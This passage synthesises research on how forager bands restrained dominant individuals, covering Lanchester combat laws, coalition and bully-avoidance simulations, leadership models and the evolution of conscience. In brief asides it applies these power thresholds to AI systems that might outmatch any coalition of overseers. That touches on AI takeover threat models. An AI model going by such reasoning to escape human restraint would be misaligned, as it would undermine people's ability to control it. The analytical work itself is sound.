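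Settled foragers could also have made up a larger share of the population than of the territory. Singh and Glowacki imagine a region of 500 equal patches, with one at the highest density known among New Guinean foragers (2,500 people per 100 square kilometres) and the other 499 at the density of the Ju/'hoansi (10 to 16). Between a quarter and a third of the people would live in the one crowded patch. If such places lasted, a large minority of our ancestors could have lived under conditions that favoured social ranks. But the example uses an extreme density from the recent past, and it shows only what would follow if early people had reached it.

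Other researchers accept the ecological explanation but still think inequality came late. Smith and colleagues write that archaeologists rarely find institutionalised inequality before the Holocene, the warm period that began about 11,700 years ago, though they note that some contest this and that brief episodes may turn out to have been more common. Smith, Mattison and DiNapoli likewise write in *Institutionalized Inequality in Small-Scale Societies* that sustained evidence of it is nearly absent until about 12,000 years ago. Smith and colleagues suggest that climate may explain the timing. Temperatures swung widely and often during the Pleistocene, so a good fishing or hunting ground might not stay good long enough for a family to hold it and pass it on. In the steadier Holocene, controlling the best places became worthwhile. This explanation works better for wild cereals and migrating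 herds than for shellfish, which people kept collecting on the South African coast even at the height of the last Ice Age.

Singh and Glowacki also argue from psychology. If bands had severely punished domineering people for most of our history, it is puzzling that so many people still want to dominate. If there had been many kinds of society, the desire would have been an advantage often enough to persist. Boehm could reply that it survived because levelling taught people when to hide it. His account requires the desire to have survived, since otherwise bands would have had no would-be dominators to hold down. Both accounts therefore predict that people today seek status, so the fact that they do cannot decide between them.

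The sceptics' own model includes small, mobile and fairly equal bands among the societies of the Late Pleistocene, and accepts that these bands needed sanctions against bullies because people in them tried to dominate one another. A species that lived under chiefs in some places and as equals in others still needed the ability to live without an alpha, which other apes lack even though they own nothing. That ability could have been useful wherever food was scattered, even if only some of our ancestors lived in such places at any one time. The sceptics' case is stronger against theories that need equality to have been nearly universal for hundreds of thousands of years, such as theories that killing domineering men put steady pressure on human genes. That pressure would have been weaker and less even if many men could have moved to places where domineering behaviour brought rewards.

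## How much stronger one individual must be to defeat a coalition

Boehm's coalitions, Woodburn's archers and Wrangham's conspirators could keep a band equal only if they could kill its strongest member. How strong he would have to be to withstand them depends on how the attackers' strengths combine. Ten men together might be ten times as strong as one, a hundred times as strong, or hardly stronger if they get in each other's way. One of the best-known models of how bands became equal combines the attackers' strengths using a theory of battles between armies.

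### Lanchester's two laws

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out the theory during the First World War with air combat in mind, and a Russian, M. Osipov, reached the same result independently. The mathematician Niall MacKay explains it as follows in *Lanchester combat models* (2005).

Red has R fighters and Green has G, and everyone can attack any opponent at any moment. Each Red fighter puts r Greens out of action per minute, and each Green fighter puts g Reds out of action. Red therefore loses g × G fighters per minute, and Green loses r × R.

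The quantity rR² − gG² stays constant during the battle, because rR² and gG² shrink at the same rate, 2 × rR × gG, as the two sides lose fighters. If the quantity is positive at the start, it is still positive when one side runs out of fighters, so that side must be Green. By this *square law*, a side's fighting strength is its members' effectiveness multiplied by the square of their number.

A numerical advantage is squared because the larger side does more damage and also spreads the damage it suffers over more people. If Red has twice as many fighters but each Green fighter is three times as effective, Red wins, because two squared is four, which is more than three.

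If Green can instead catch the Reds in two equal halves, one after the other, Green wins with nearly 60% of its fighters left. In general, fighting in N equal parts, one after another, divides a force's strength by N. If n people attack one at a time, their strength therefore falls from n² to n, so it grows only in proportion to their numbers. This is the *linear law*, which Lanchester thought described hand-to-hand fighting before firearms. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* describes the same pattern in animal battles that consist of separate duels, where spare members of the larger group wait until an opponent is free.

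### One fighter against n

A lone fighter needs n² times the average strength of n opponents to match them if they all attack at once, because a group's fighting power then grows with the square of its number. If he fights them one at a time, he needs n times their average strength. Against ten men, he needs a hundred times their average strength in the first case and ten times in the second.

Strength here means how quickly a fighter disables others multiplied by how much harm he can take. A man who is ten times as good as his neighbours on both counts is a hundred times as strong. To match ten neighbours who fight him one at a time, he needs to be only a little over three times as good on both.

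The square law slightly overstates the strength a lone fighter needs, because it assumes that each side wears away smoothly, so that a half-beaten man hits half as hard. Suppose instead that he fights at full power until he falls. If he faces ten attackers, all ten hit him while he deals with the first, nine while he deals with the second, and so on down to one. The total is 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55, so he needs 55 times the strength of each attacker. For n attackers, the multiple is n(n+1)/2, or roughly half of n².

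The square law may also fail when one side is far superior. MacKay considers a small, very effective force facing a huge, much weaker one. The superior fighters find targets everywhere, while most of their opponents cannot engage them. In the early stages, the superior force then wins whenever it would win under the linear law, even if the square law predicts its defeat, though it may still lose later. So the threshold for outmatching a crowd of n could be much closer to n than to n² in the case where outmatching is most likely.

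### How well the laws fit real fights

Neither law fits the records of large battles well, including those of Kursk, the 1943 tank battle between Germany and the Soviet Union. Researchers who estimated the exponent from the data found very different values in different battles. In one analysis of many battles the exponent was 0.7, which would make numbers matter even less than under the linear law. MacKay was not surprised, since a well-documented battle was probably a series of small engagements rather than one large fight. These data are also a poor guide to a fight in which ten neighbours attack one man.

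Experiments with ants show that terrain affects how well a few strong fighters do against many weaker ones. *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* describes battles that were simulated in a computer game and then staged with real ants. Small armies of large ants did better against large armies of small ants on complex ground than on simple ground. In CSIRO's *Ant wars*, Lymbery, one of the researchers, explains that a large army does best when it can surround its enemies, which is harder in tunnels, alleyways or difficult terrain. A man attacked by his neighbours in a narrow gully would have a similar advantage.

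Members of a coalition also have to be in the same place. Gareta García, van de Waal and colleagues (2026), in *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size*, reviewed 33 studies of conflicts between animal groups. Larger groups won more often than chance would predict in 25 of them. Smaller groups won more often in only one, a study of vervet monkeys in South Africa. The team examined vervets there and found that larger groups were more scattered, and that a group was more likely to win when it was less scattered than its rival. These contests were all between groups rather than against a lone individual, but the same problem would affect a band whose members were foraging in different directions when a bully struck.

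### Alliances that appear suddenly

Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, used the square law to simulate groups of competing individuals. Each individual has a fixed fighting ability between 0 and 10, and pairs come into conflict at random. Others who notice may take a side, based on their *affinity*, a number for how well disposed one individual is towards another. Someone who considers helping does so only 5% of the time at zero affinity, and almost always at very high affinity.

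After a fight, affinity rises between those who won together and falls between opponents. In most runs it also rises a little between those who lost together. All affinities fade with time. Individuals in the model don't consider whether joining a fight is worth the risk, although real people may.

The strength of a coalition is the average ability of its members multiplied by the square of their number. If two sides have strengths A and B, the first wins with probability A ÷ (A + B).

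If ten men of strength 5 fight one man of strength 10, the ten have a combined strength of 5 × 10² = 500 under the square law and win with probability 500 ÷ (500 + 10), or about 98%. Under the linear law, their combined strength is 5 × 10 = 50, and they win with probability 50 ÷ (50 + 10), or about 83%. To have an even chance, the one man would need a strength of 500 under the square law and 50 under the linear law.

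The formula for the chance of winning is only a convenient assumption, and it may overstate the chances of a man who fights his neighbours in turn. He would have a two in three chance against each of them. Even if he recovered fully between fights, he would beat all ten only 1.7% of the time, because a single loss would defeat him. For an even chance of beating all ten, he would need to be about fourteen times as strong as each of them.

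Under these rules, the square law makes even small coalitions strong. Two members of average ability have a strength of 5 × 4 = 20, so they beat the strongest possible individual two times in three. Rough parity is therefore an assumption of the simulations, not a finding. The simulations test whether coalitions will form and last when no individual could defeat them all.

A small increase in group size, or in how many fights members noticed, how readily they helped or how long they remembered, sometimes took groups suddenly from having no alliances to having at least one whose members always supported each other. Gavrilets and colleagues compare this to a phase transition, such as water freezing. Once a strong alliance had formed, it usually lasted.

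An alliance does not necessarily make a group equal. Members of the same alliance had similar success, which depended little on how well each fought, but success could differ greatly between alliances. A group of twenty in which six allies win most disputes may be as unequal as one with an alpha.

When new members inherited social ties, from a parent in some runs and from a role model in others, a single alliance could grow to include the whole group within several generations. Larger alliances won more fights, so their members were more successful and passed their ties to more successors. The strongest individuals still tended to do slightly better than the rest.

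The group-wide alliance was not always stable. In one run, the dominant alliance held together while it excluded at least one member of the group, but fell apart soon after it absorbed everyone, because every remaining fight was then between allies. A group-wide alliance is estimated to last only if average affinity is high relative to the spread of affinities, so that chance quarrels do not turn any pair into enemies. The square of the average must be about ten times the variance.

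If real bands worked like this, resisting an upstart would help hold them together, and a band without an upstart would be more likely to split into factions. This is a conjecture from a model that leaves out marriage, exchange and everything else that gives neighbours a reason to reconcile.

Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that better memory, greater awareness of others' quarrels and larger groups pushed our ancestors past the threshold. They call it an important empirical question whether apes and humans are really on opposite sides of it, and the simulations don't resolve that question.

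### A threshold for gossip

In *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (2017), the heart researchers Calmettes and Weiss tried to show that language could have caused egalitarianism. They simulated a band of 15 men, each with a *dominance score* that combines his will and ability to dominate with his resentment of being dominated. The score is zero at birth, peaks at age 25 and returns to zero at 50, when he dies.

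A coalition's score is the sum of its members' scores multiplied by a *gossip factor*, which represents how well they can use language to organise against others. The factor shrinks as the coalition grows, since gossip takes time, and at 150 members it is half its maximum. A man joins a coalition only if he raises its score and the new score is higher than his own.

Calmettes and Weiss raised the maximum gossip factor in small steps and simulated the band for 100 years at each step. Below about 0.15, the man with the highest score always ranked first. Between about 0.15 and 0.35, first place switched between one man and a coalition of all fifteen, depending on whether an exceptionally dominant man was in his prime. Above that, the coalition of all fifteen always ranked first. No coalition of intermediate size ever ranked first, so the band went directly from having an alpha to having none.

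They also derived the threshold as a formula. The whole band outranks its strongest member when

gossip factor × λ > (highest individual score ÷ sum of all scores) × [1 + (N ÷ 150)²]

Here "gossip factor" means its maximum value, N is the number of men, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the coalition's strength left after free-riding. With 15 men, the expression in square brackets is 1.01, so it barely changes the threshold. If nobody free-rides, the threshold is almost exactly the strongest man's share of the band's total score, so a man with 15% of the total loses first place once the gossip factor passes about 0.15. When each possible coalition received a random value of λ, the change came at 0.18 instead.

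If one man has strength 10 and ten others have strength 5 each, the total is 60 and his share is one sixth, so the threshold is about 0.17. But the sum in the formula includes the strongest man, and a band that wants to restrain him has to overpower him without his help. Leaving him out reduces the sum to 50 and raises the threshold to 0.2.

The difference is small here but decisive when one man is much stronger than the others. If the gossip factor cannot exceed 1, a coalition cannot count for more than the sum of its members, so the others cannot outrank a man whose score is higher than all of theirs combined, however well they communicate. Calmettes and Weiss set no such limit, although the runs they report use values no higher than 1.

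Suppose the strongest man has a score of 60 and ten others have 5 each. His share of the total is 60 ÷ 110, so the formula gives a threshold of about 0.55. If a coalition's score is 0.8 times the sum of its members' scores, all eleven together score about 88, more than his 60, and the band counts as egalitarian. But the other ten score only about 40 without him. He gains by joining the coalition, but nothing stops him from ruling it. Calmettes and Weiss argue that an alpha must either join or drop to the bottom, which is true only if the others could outrank him on their own.

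Under the square law, such a man is still in danger. A group's fighting strength is its average strength times n², or its summed strength times n, so the equivalent of the gossip factor for ten men is 10. The ten would have a fighting strength of 500 against his 60, and he would need ten times their summed strength to match them.

The biologist Yasuo Ihara (2024), in *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution*, uses a similar multiplier for coalitions of two. He suggests that it could rise above 1 where partners communicate well and divide the work. If it falls below 1, an ally can make a fighter weaker than he was alone. With a multiplier of 0.8, a fighter of strength 10 and an ally of strength 2 have a combined strength of 0.8 × 12 = 9.6.

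### Giving weapons to apes

Calmettes and Weiss also simulated what would happen if apes with an alpha acquired weapons. They set the gossip factor at 0.03, far below the threshold, in a community of 30 chimpanzees with 10 fertile females. Births and deaths balanced at about 67 a year per 1,000 animals, and 2 of those deaths were killings within the group. The community stayed at about the same size for 500 years.

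They then multiplied the killings by 200. According to the figures they used, chimpanzees and human foragers kill members of their own groups at similar rates, but chimpanzees physically attack each other 200 to 300 times as often. From this they inferred that weapons might make each attack 200 times as deadly. Total deaths rose to 465 per 1,000 a year, and the community died out within 90 years. In 1,000 repetitions, the median time to extinction was 75 years.

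They conclude that equality may have had to come before weapons, the reverse of the order Gintis and colleagues proposed. Once everyone belonged to the ruling coalition, killing a member would only weaken the coalition, and weapons would then make equality more secure in the way Bingham described.

The simulation assumes that armed apes would fight as often as unarmed ones. Extinction was inevitable once deaths outnumbered births by seven to one, so the simulation adds little to that assumption. Animals that survived a few such fights might well become more cautious, as people with bows seem to be. The published figures are also hard to reconcile, since a community of 30 that lost 40% of its members every year would disappear in about ten years, not 75. But the argument raises the fair question of how, under the weapons theory, groups survived the period when weapons were already deadly and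 quarrels were still frequent.

### What the thresholds depend on

The models give very different answers to the question of how strong one man must be to match ten men of strength 5.

| How the strength of the ten combines | Strength he needs |
|---|---|
| All attack at once (square law) | 500 |
| All attack at once, and he fights at full power until he falls | 275 |
| They attack one at a time (linear law) | 50 |
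| Gossip factor of 1 | 50 |
| Gossip factor of 0.5 | 25 |
| Gossip factor of 0.15 | 7.5 |

With a gossip factor of 0.15, a man only twice as strong as his neighbours outmatches them all, whereas under the square law no one could come close to outmatching ten similarly equipped people. Rough parity therefore depends as much on how well people can combine their strength as on how strong the strongest person is.

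These figures assume that the strong man is alone. Allies help him more than their own strength would suggest, because they draw attacks away from him. MacKay shows that, under the square law, a mixed force's strength is the average effectiveness of its members times the square of their number. Suppose again that a man of strength 10 lives among ten men of strength 5. If four join him, his side has a strength of 150 against 180 for the other six, and his opponents win 55% of the time. If a fifth joins him, his side has 210 against 125, and his opponents win only 37% of the time. This closely matches Hobbes's remark that one or two additions can decide the outcome between small groups.

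Even two followers greatly reduce the strength one man needs to match a coalition. Alone, he would need a strength of 500 to match ten men. If two of the ten join him, a strength of 97 is enough.

Neither the linear law nor the square law accounts for surprise, because both assume that the two sides exchange blows from the start. If the coalition's first arrow disables the strong man, its size does not matter, but it matters again if he survives the shot, as /Twi did for a while. If a strong man catches ten opponents separately, the fight moves from the square law towards the linear one, and the strength he needs falls from a hundred times that of each opponent to about ten times.

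The models also assume that each attacker does some harm and that the harm adds up. If an individual's armour stopped every stone, or he healed faster than his opponents could wound him, their effectiveness against him would be zero, however many of them there were. He might therefore outmatch everyone without being n² times as strong, which is one reason these thresholds apply only loosely to AI systems.

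Gavrilets and colleagues speculated that hierarchy returned with the first civilisations because technological and cultural advances made the size of a coalition less important than control over resources such as weapons, information and food. Differences in individual fighting ability would then have grown enormously and the square law would no longer have applied, making equality unstable. They did not simulate this change, and it conflicts with Bingham's view that better weapons favour the larger side. The two views can be reconciled if a weapon's effect depends on who can get one. The number of attackers still matters when anyone can make a bow, but a weapon that only a few can afford or operate strengthens only those few.

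## When others join against the strongest, and when they do not

A band that could defeat its strongest member may still leave him alone. Suppose a bully takes food worth 3 from each of ten neighbours. Any six of them could overpower him, but each attacker runs a risk of injury as bad as losing food worth 1. If the attack succeeds, all ten keep their food, including any who stayed at home. A neighbour therefore gains by joining only if he expects exactly five others to attack. With fewer, the attack would fail even with his help, and with more, it would succeed without him.

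Six men who trusted one another could agree to act, since each would know that the plan fails without him. But if one of them suspects that another will stay away, or that a seventh will turn up, he has a reason to drop out. Models of coalitions differ mainly in what keeps people from dropping out, and in which other responses to a bully they include.

### Waiting until enough others are willing

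One solution is to find out who is willing to punish before anybody takes a risk. Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles modelled this in *Coordinated punishment of defectors sustains cooperation and can proliferate when rare* (2010). Group members who are prepared to punish signal this, which leaves them slightly worse off. Everyone then decides whether to contribute to a joint project, and the punishers act against non-contributors only if enough people have signalled. If too few have, the punishers lose only the small amount it took to signal. In earlier models punishers acted however few they were, so when they were rare, each bore the full burden of punishing and they died out.

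Boyd and colleagues also assumed that punishers' total loss from punishing somebody falls as more people take part. Suppose the total loss is 12 divided by the number of punishers. A lone punisher then loses 12, two lose 6 between them, or 3 each, and four lose 3 between them, or 0.75 each. With both assumptions, punishment could spread even when it was rare at first, and it left groups better off on average.

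The criticism that Wiessner recorded among the Ju/'hoansi could work as a signal of this kind. But the offenders in the model are shirkers. A man who is much stronger than his neighbours is more dangerous to punish and takes more people to punish, and the signals may warn him.

### Why a bystander might help the victim

People must also gain something by stopping a bully who is robbing somebody else. Gavrilets (2012), in *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome*, looked for a reason to intervene that would apply even to animals without language or morality. In his model, an owner finds food worth b, and a bully may try to take it. Each can fight or back down. If both fight, the owner wins with probability p, and in the simplest version the fight reduces each one's payoff by c.

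| | Bully backs down | Bully fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner backs down** | Owner gets b, bully gets 0 | Owner gets 0, bully gets b |
| **Owner fights** | Owner gets b, bully gets 0 | Owner gets pb − c, bully gets (1 − p)b − c |

In the simulations, the harm from losing a fight was two to eight times the value of the food, and the harm from winning was between a tenth and four tenths of the harm from losing. Even when fights did the least harm, an owner should fight a determined bully only if his chance of winning is above about 71%. Weaker owners therefore usually give up their food without a fight, and the strong end up with most of it.

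A third individual sees each conflict and may help the owner. The helper never gets any of the food, so he can only lose directly by helping. He may still gain because his reproductive success depends on how much food he has compared with the others. Gavrilets sets each individual's share of the group's offspring in proportion to his total food raised to a power β.

Suppose β is 2 and the three members of a group have 4, 2 and 2 units of food. The bystander, who has 2, gets 4 ÷ (16 + 4 + 4), or about 17% of the offspring. If the strongest takes one unit from the other weak member, the totals become 5, 2 and 1, and the bystander's share drops to 4 ÷ (25 + 4 + 1), or about 13%. He would do better to prevent the theft if doing so took less than about a quarter of a unit of his own food. In a similar group of ten, with nine weak members who have 2 units each, the limit would be only about a tenth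 of a unit. If β is 1, the theft does not affect his share.

These gains are small compared with the harm of losing a fight, so helping should benefit the helper only if it is very unlikely to lose. The simulations fit this. A pair's strength is the average strength of its members multiplied by 2 to the power α, and helping evolved when α was at least 3, which makes a pair at least eight times as strong as its average member. Under Lanchester's square law, it would be only four times as strong. Helping also evolved more easily in small groups, where competition to reproduce was intense, and where individuals judged one another's strength accurately. Some bullying continued, but much less than before.

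Gavrilets allowed only one helper, but expected that several would strengthen the effect. His theory requires reproductive success to rise more than proportionally with food. This is plausible for male apes, because a few males father many of the young, but less so for foragers, because most men have one wife. The theory may therefore be a better explanation of how our ancestors began to resist bullies than of why recent foragers still do.

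### Siding with the stronger

A bystander can also help the bully, as often happens in other primates. Primatologists call a coalition *conservative* if both partners outrank their target, *revolutionary* if both rank below it, and *bridging* if one ranks above and one below. Bissonnette, Perry and colleagues (2015) report in *Coalitions in theory and reality* that conservative coalitions seem to be the most common kind in animals when the supporter is not related to the individual he helps. Ihara lists 1,188 coalitions of male bonnet macaques from earlier fieldwork, of which half were conservative and 13% revolutionary. Among chimpanzees, 8 of 13 coalitions were revolutionary at Taï in Ivory Coast, but only 5 of 19 were at Mahale.

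Ihara explains this pattern with a model of three individuals who know one another's strengths. Two of them fight over something, and the third may help either or stay out. The third always benefits from backing the stronger side if each winner gets the full gain, as when both rise in rank, or if the winners split the gain equally. It can benefit from backing the weaker side only if the winners divide the gain according to strength, because a strong ally would then take most of it.

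Even then, two weak individuals must fight much better together than apart. In Ihara's model, a pair's strength is s times the sum of its members' strengths, and k is the cost of losing divided by the benefit of winning. The two weaker individuals can ally only if s is greater than 1 + 2k, and how much greater s must be depends on the strengths of all three individuals. If these are 5, 4 and 3 and k is 0.2, the middle one prefers to help the weakest against the strongest when s is above 1.6, and the weakest prefers to help the middle one when s is above 1.8.

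For two fighters, the square law is equivalent to an s of 2, so it would be enough in Ihara's model, although it was not enough in Gavrilets's. The results differ because helpers share what they win in Ihara's model but get nothing directly in Gavrilets's. A weaker man should therefore be more willing to join a coalition that takes the bully's meat than to defend a neighbour's meat.

A strong individual can also prevent a coalition by giving his rivals different reasons to stay loyal. Bissonnette and colleagues describe a game that the primatologist Ronald Noë applied to coalitions among male baboons. Every winning pair must include the one strong player, so he can bargain with two weaker partners in turn and keep most of what the pair wins. Observers have seen captive and wild chimpanzees play partners off against each other in this way.

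### Allies who may turn on one another

Anyone who joins against the strongest also has to consider what his allies will do after they win. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model this in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In the simplest version, each person has a fixed amount of power, and a coalition whose members together hold more than half of the total can exclude everyone else. Nobody can make a binding promise, so the winners may then split again by the same rule. A coalition lasts only if no smaller group within it could exclude the rest and then hold together itself.

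Suppose four people have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The total is 22, so a coalition needs more than 11 to win, and the strongest person cannot win alone. If he allies with any one or two of the others, he has more than half of that coalition's power and can exclude his partners afterwards. If he allies with the people with 4 and 5, for example, he has 10 out of 19. Anyone who foresees this refuses to join him.

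The other three have 12 together, which is enough to exclude him. Within the coalition, any two could exclude the third, since even the weakest two, with 3 and 4, have 7 of the 12. But the stronger of the two would then exclude the weaker. The weaker of any pair therefore has reason to keep the third member as protection against the stronger, so the three stay together.

If the strongest has 13 instead of 10, he has more than half of the total of 25 and rules alone, since the other three have only 12 together. Under the square law the three would still defeat him easily, with a fighting strength of 36, so the threshold depends on the assumption that their power simply adds up.

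The weak can also fail to unite against the strongest because they fear the second strongest. Suppose four people have powers of 3, 4, 8 and 10. The three weaker people could win with 15 out of 25, but the person with 8 would then have more than half of their coalition's power and could exclude the other two. Instead, 3, 8 and 10 rule together and exclude 4. None of these three has more than half of their combined power, so none can exclude the other two. The two strongest prefer 3 to 4 as a partner because a weaker partner leaves more for them.

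The model does not predict an equal band. When everyone has roughly the same power, the only lasting coalitions have 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on members, so in a band of ten men, seven would exclude the other three. Anthropologists have found coalitions of older men who dominated everyone else, but the bands at the centre of Boehm's argument did not usually have such cliques. Their members had kin on several sides, needed one another's help, and could leave or take revenge with an arrow. Any of these could mean that a coalition loses more by excluding somebody than the model assumes.

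### Avoiding the bully

Neighbours who cannot organise a coalition may be able to avoid the bully. Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding the bullies*, simulated groups, typically of 20 agents, ranked by fighting ability. In each round every agent visits one other, and each of the two either behaves aggressively or gives way. If only one is aggressive, that agent gets 1 and the other gets 0.4. If both give way, each gets 0.6. If both are aggressive, the higher-ranking agent gets f, which varies between 0 and 1, and the other gets nothing. Agents repeat whatever has given them high payoffs.

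Without differences in rank, agents learn a convention that avoids fights, such as always giving way to visitors. When the agents met at random, the highest-ranking one stopped following the convention once f reached 0.4, because it then did at least as well by fighting as by giving way. At about 0.7 the convention collapsed, and the top half of the group was always aggressive while the bottom half always gave way.

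When agents could choose whom to visit, most of them kept the convention even at the highest values of f. Agents learned independently not to visit those who were aggressive at home, so bullies received few visitors or none. Lower-ranking agents received more visits and earned more than the bullies. In a third version, rank depended on recent earnings. Bullies lost visitors, then income, then rank, and then learned to give way again. Every agent went through this cycle, and long-term inequality disappeared.

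These agents needed no language or agreement, but the rules of the simulation protected them from much of what a bully can do. A simulated bully could make only one visit per round, and a host who gave way to him lost no more than to any other aggressive visitor. A real bully could follow his neighbours to their new camp, take all their food, or stop them from visiting one another. Foley and colleagues acknowledge assuming that bullies cannot change the situation in such ways. Their result therefore supports the exit theory only where the strong need the company of the weak more than the weak need theirs.

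### Putting up with a useful leader

People who could remove a powerful man may decide they are better off with him. *A theory of leadership in human cooperative groups* (Hooper, Kaplan and Boone, 2010) starts with groups that have to police themselves. In one example, each member can give up 1 unit to produce 2 units, which the whole group shares equally. In a group of five, a contributor gets back only 0.4 units, so nobody contributes unless forced to.

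Some members may act as monitors. A monitor loses 0.05 per round for each other member it watches and 0.15 for each shirker it punishes, while the punished shirker loses 1.5. After being punished once, shirkers contribute for as long as the group continues, and after each round there is a 90% chance of another. With these figures, a single monitor among shirkers comes out ahead in groups of up to 13 but not in a group of 14.

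Monitors face the same problem as the men attacking a bully. Members who contribute but leave the monitoring to others do better than the monitors. As groups get larger, the number of monitors dwindles until cooperation collapses. Hooper and colleagues propose that members may then prefer to give a leader a share of what they produce in return for supervising them. Members benefit from this when a task needs more people than can work together without a leader, and the gain from the larger group exceeds the leader's share. Inuit whaling captains and the leaders of Amazonian poison-fishing expeditions are examples of such leaders in otherwise fairly equal societies.

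The argument assumes that members can refuse to join. If they can't, the leader can take a larger share than his work is worth to them. Hooper and colleagues note that countless despots have used the same theory to justify their power.

Laboratory experiments support part of the argument. Players typically decide how much money to put into a common fund, which the experimenter increases and divides equally, and can then pay to reduce one another's earnings. In *Constraining free riding in public goods games*, Rick O'Gorman, Joseph Henrich and Mark Van Vugt (2009) compared groups in which everyone could punish with groups in which only one person could. The two kinds of group cooperated equally well, but those with a single punisher made larger profits because they spent less on punishment.

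Nikos Nikiforakis, Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, made some players' punishments more effective than others'. These groups cooperated about as well as groups with the same average punishment effectiveness in which all players' punishments were equally effective. The stronger punishers contributed about as much as the rest, but punished more and earned more. Wojtek Przepiorka and Andreas Diekmann (2013), in *Individual heterogeneity and costly punishment*, let a single volunteer punish a wrongdoer for the whole group. When punishing was cheaper for one player, groups tended to leave it to that player without discussing it.

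Unequal power can therefore make it easier to enforce rules, because everybody knows who should act. But this does not help when the strongest player breaks the rules. The three experiments tested whether people punish those who contribute too little, not whether the weak would join forces to remove a strong punisher. The stakes were also small sums of money, so we can learn little from them about a fight in which somebody might die.

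### The gap that Wrangham pointed out

Wrangham (2021) assumed that subordinates always gain by killing a selfish alpha when they can do so at little risk to themselves. He knew of no formal model that supported this assumption, but he cited Gavrilets's work and Ihara's *A mathematical model of social selection favoring reduced aggression* (2020) as relevant.

In Ihara's 2020 model, one of three individuals attacks another, and the third decides whether to take sides. The model predicts coalitions only between the two weaker individuals, and the strongest can end up with less than either of them. Weaker fighters can then have more offspring, provided that individuals must collaborate to get food and communicate well enough to be stronger together. The 2024 version adds a cost of losing a fight and no longer lets individuals influence who helps them. It predicts coalitions against the weak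 as well, so the earlier result depends on details of the set-up.

Both versions describe open contests over a resource, in which the target fights back and stays in the group afterwards. A planned killing takes the target by surprise and removes him permanently, so a model of it would also have to include what he would have done later and who would replace him.

Suppose an alpha takes food worth 3 a month from each subordinate, and his skill in hunting or defence brings each of them 1. Each subordinate would gain 2 a month from his death, or 48 if the group lasts another two years, so even a fairly dangerous attack could be worthwhile. If his skill brings each of them 4, they lose by killing him even if the attack takes no effort and carries no risk. Making a killing easier or safer doesn't change that, so Wrangham's "always" is too strong unless "selfish" already excludes an alpha who gives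 more than he takes.

The subordinates also gain nothing if the next alpha is no better. Wrangham answers that they could kill him too, but this works only if most of them stay willing to act against one of their own. The example with powers of 3, 4, 8 and 10 shows how a strong ally can make the weaker ones unwilling to move against the first alpha.

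## Whether the threat of killing changed human motives or only behaviour

A group that can kill a bully at little risk gives all its members a reason to behave well. If people behave well only for that reason, they should stop once nobody can punish them. But if groups killed domineering people for thousands of generations, the descendants of those who survived might have come to care about other people, or about following rules, for their own sake, and so might behave well even without the threat.

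Motives could also have changed through upbringing, without an inherited change in temperament. Del Savio and Mameli suggest that foragers may at first have opposed domineering men because being dominated made their own lives worse. Later generations could have learned to think such men bad whether or not they personally gained by stopping them. Such a value can outlast the threat for as long as people keep teaching it. An inherited change in temperament would probably last much longer, because natural selection would need many generations to reverse it.

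### Conscience as a self-imposed tax

Boehm thought enforcement had produced an inherited change. As Wrangham summarises the argument, an alliance with the power to kill anyone made it dangerous to have a reputation for selfishness, causing trouble or even bringing bad luck. People who followed the group's norms were safer, and over time this favoured those who felt guilt and shame and worried about what others thought of them. Wrangham compares the resulting generosity to a tax that people impose on themselves, which harms them less than punishment would.

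A conscience can protect a person better than cautious calculation, because people can misjudge the risk of getting caught. Suppose stealing meat gains a thief 1 and getting caught loses him 50. If he puts the chance of getting caught at 1%, he expects to lose only 0.5, so he steals. If the real chance is 5%, his expected loss is 2.5, which is more than he gains, and he would have done better to feel that stealing was wrong. In a small camp full of gossip, people may have underestimated the risk often enough for such feelings to be an advantage.

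Wrangham thinks fear of punishment only partly explains why people today are good. He thinks gossip, disapproval and ostracism still shape how people behave, but that a person can also feel bound by a moral rule without thinking of punishment, because she inherited her emotions from more than 12,000 generations of ancestors who had to satisfy an alliance of men.

Such emotions might still depend on whether anyone is watching. Darwin saw conscience as a restraint on immoral acts. The biologist Richard Alexander saw it as a way of working out how morally to behave in a given situation, and he thought selection favoured people who appeared to act for the common good, even if they did not. Wrangham considers Alexander's view broadly compatible with his own, and writes that on both accounts a person should follow a moral rule unless she can be confident of escaping the consequences. If conscience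 works that way, it offers little protection against someone who no longer has to answer to anyone.

Wrangham finds support for the self-protective reading in experiments on moral judgement. People prefer harm that results from doing nothing to harm that results from an action, and they avoid touching a person who is being harmed. They also adjust their judgements to who is present, and even two black spots that look like eyes can have this effect. These habits would help people avoid blame, as the theory predicts. But the participants face disapproval every day, so the results cannot show how much of their morality would remain if nobody could punish them.

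Some concern for others probably predates the threat of execution. Wrangham limits his theory to a morality of fairness, which concerns duties and obligations, and accepts that other animals show elements of compassion. He also cites evidence of helpfulness in human infants, who are too young to have learned about capital punishment. Such motives would not disappear if the threat did, but they may not be enough to restrain a powerful individual. Wrangham supposes that the alphas of half a million years ago could be compassionate and tolerant but still took what they wanted when their interests conflicted with others'.

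### Hot temper and cold planning

Wrangham also argues that executions changed people's temper. He distinguishes reactive aggression, which is hot-tempered, from proactive aggression, which is planned and has a goal. In *Two types of aggression in human evolution* (2017), he argues that humans are unusually low in reactive aggression and high in proactive aggression compared with many primates. Chimpanzees are also high in proactive aggression, but bonobos are not.

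He told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that proactive and reactive aggression involve the same parts of the brain but different connections between them, so selection can change one without the other. Breeders can produce rats that show more proactive aggression and less reactive aggression than usual. In his account, executions selected against hot temper in people but left the ability to plan a killing intact, because men who stayed calm and made a plan killed those who reacted violently to every challenge.

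This would be a change in motives, since calmer people are less likely to lash out even where nobody could punish them. But a calm person can still be ruthless, so becoming calmer is not the same as coming to care about others.

Researchers also dispute how neatly aggression divides into reactive and proactive kinds. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* notes that the same person can show both, and *Maladaptive Aggression* describes them as partly overlapping. A man who broods over an insult for a week and then ambushes the person who gave it seems to show both at once. If the same inherited traits contribute to both kinds, selection could not easily have reduced one and kept the other. Wrangham himself writes that nobody knows how docility relates to proactive aggression.

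### Foxes, faces and skulls

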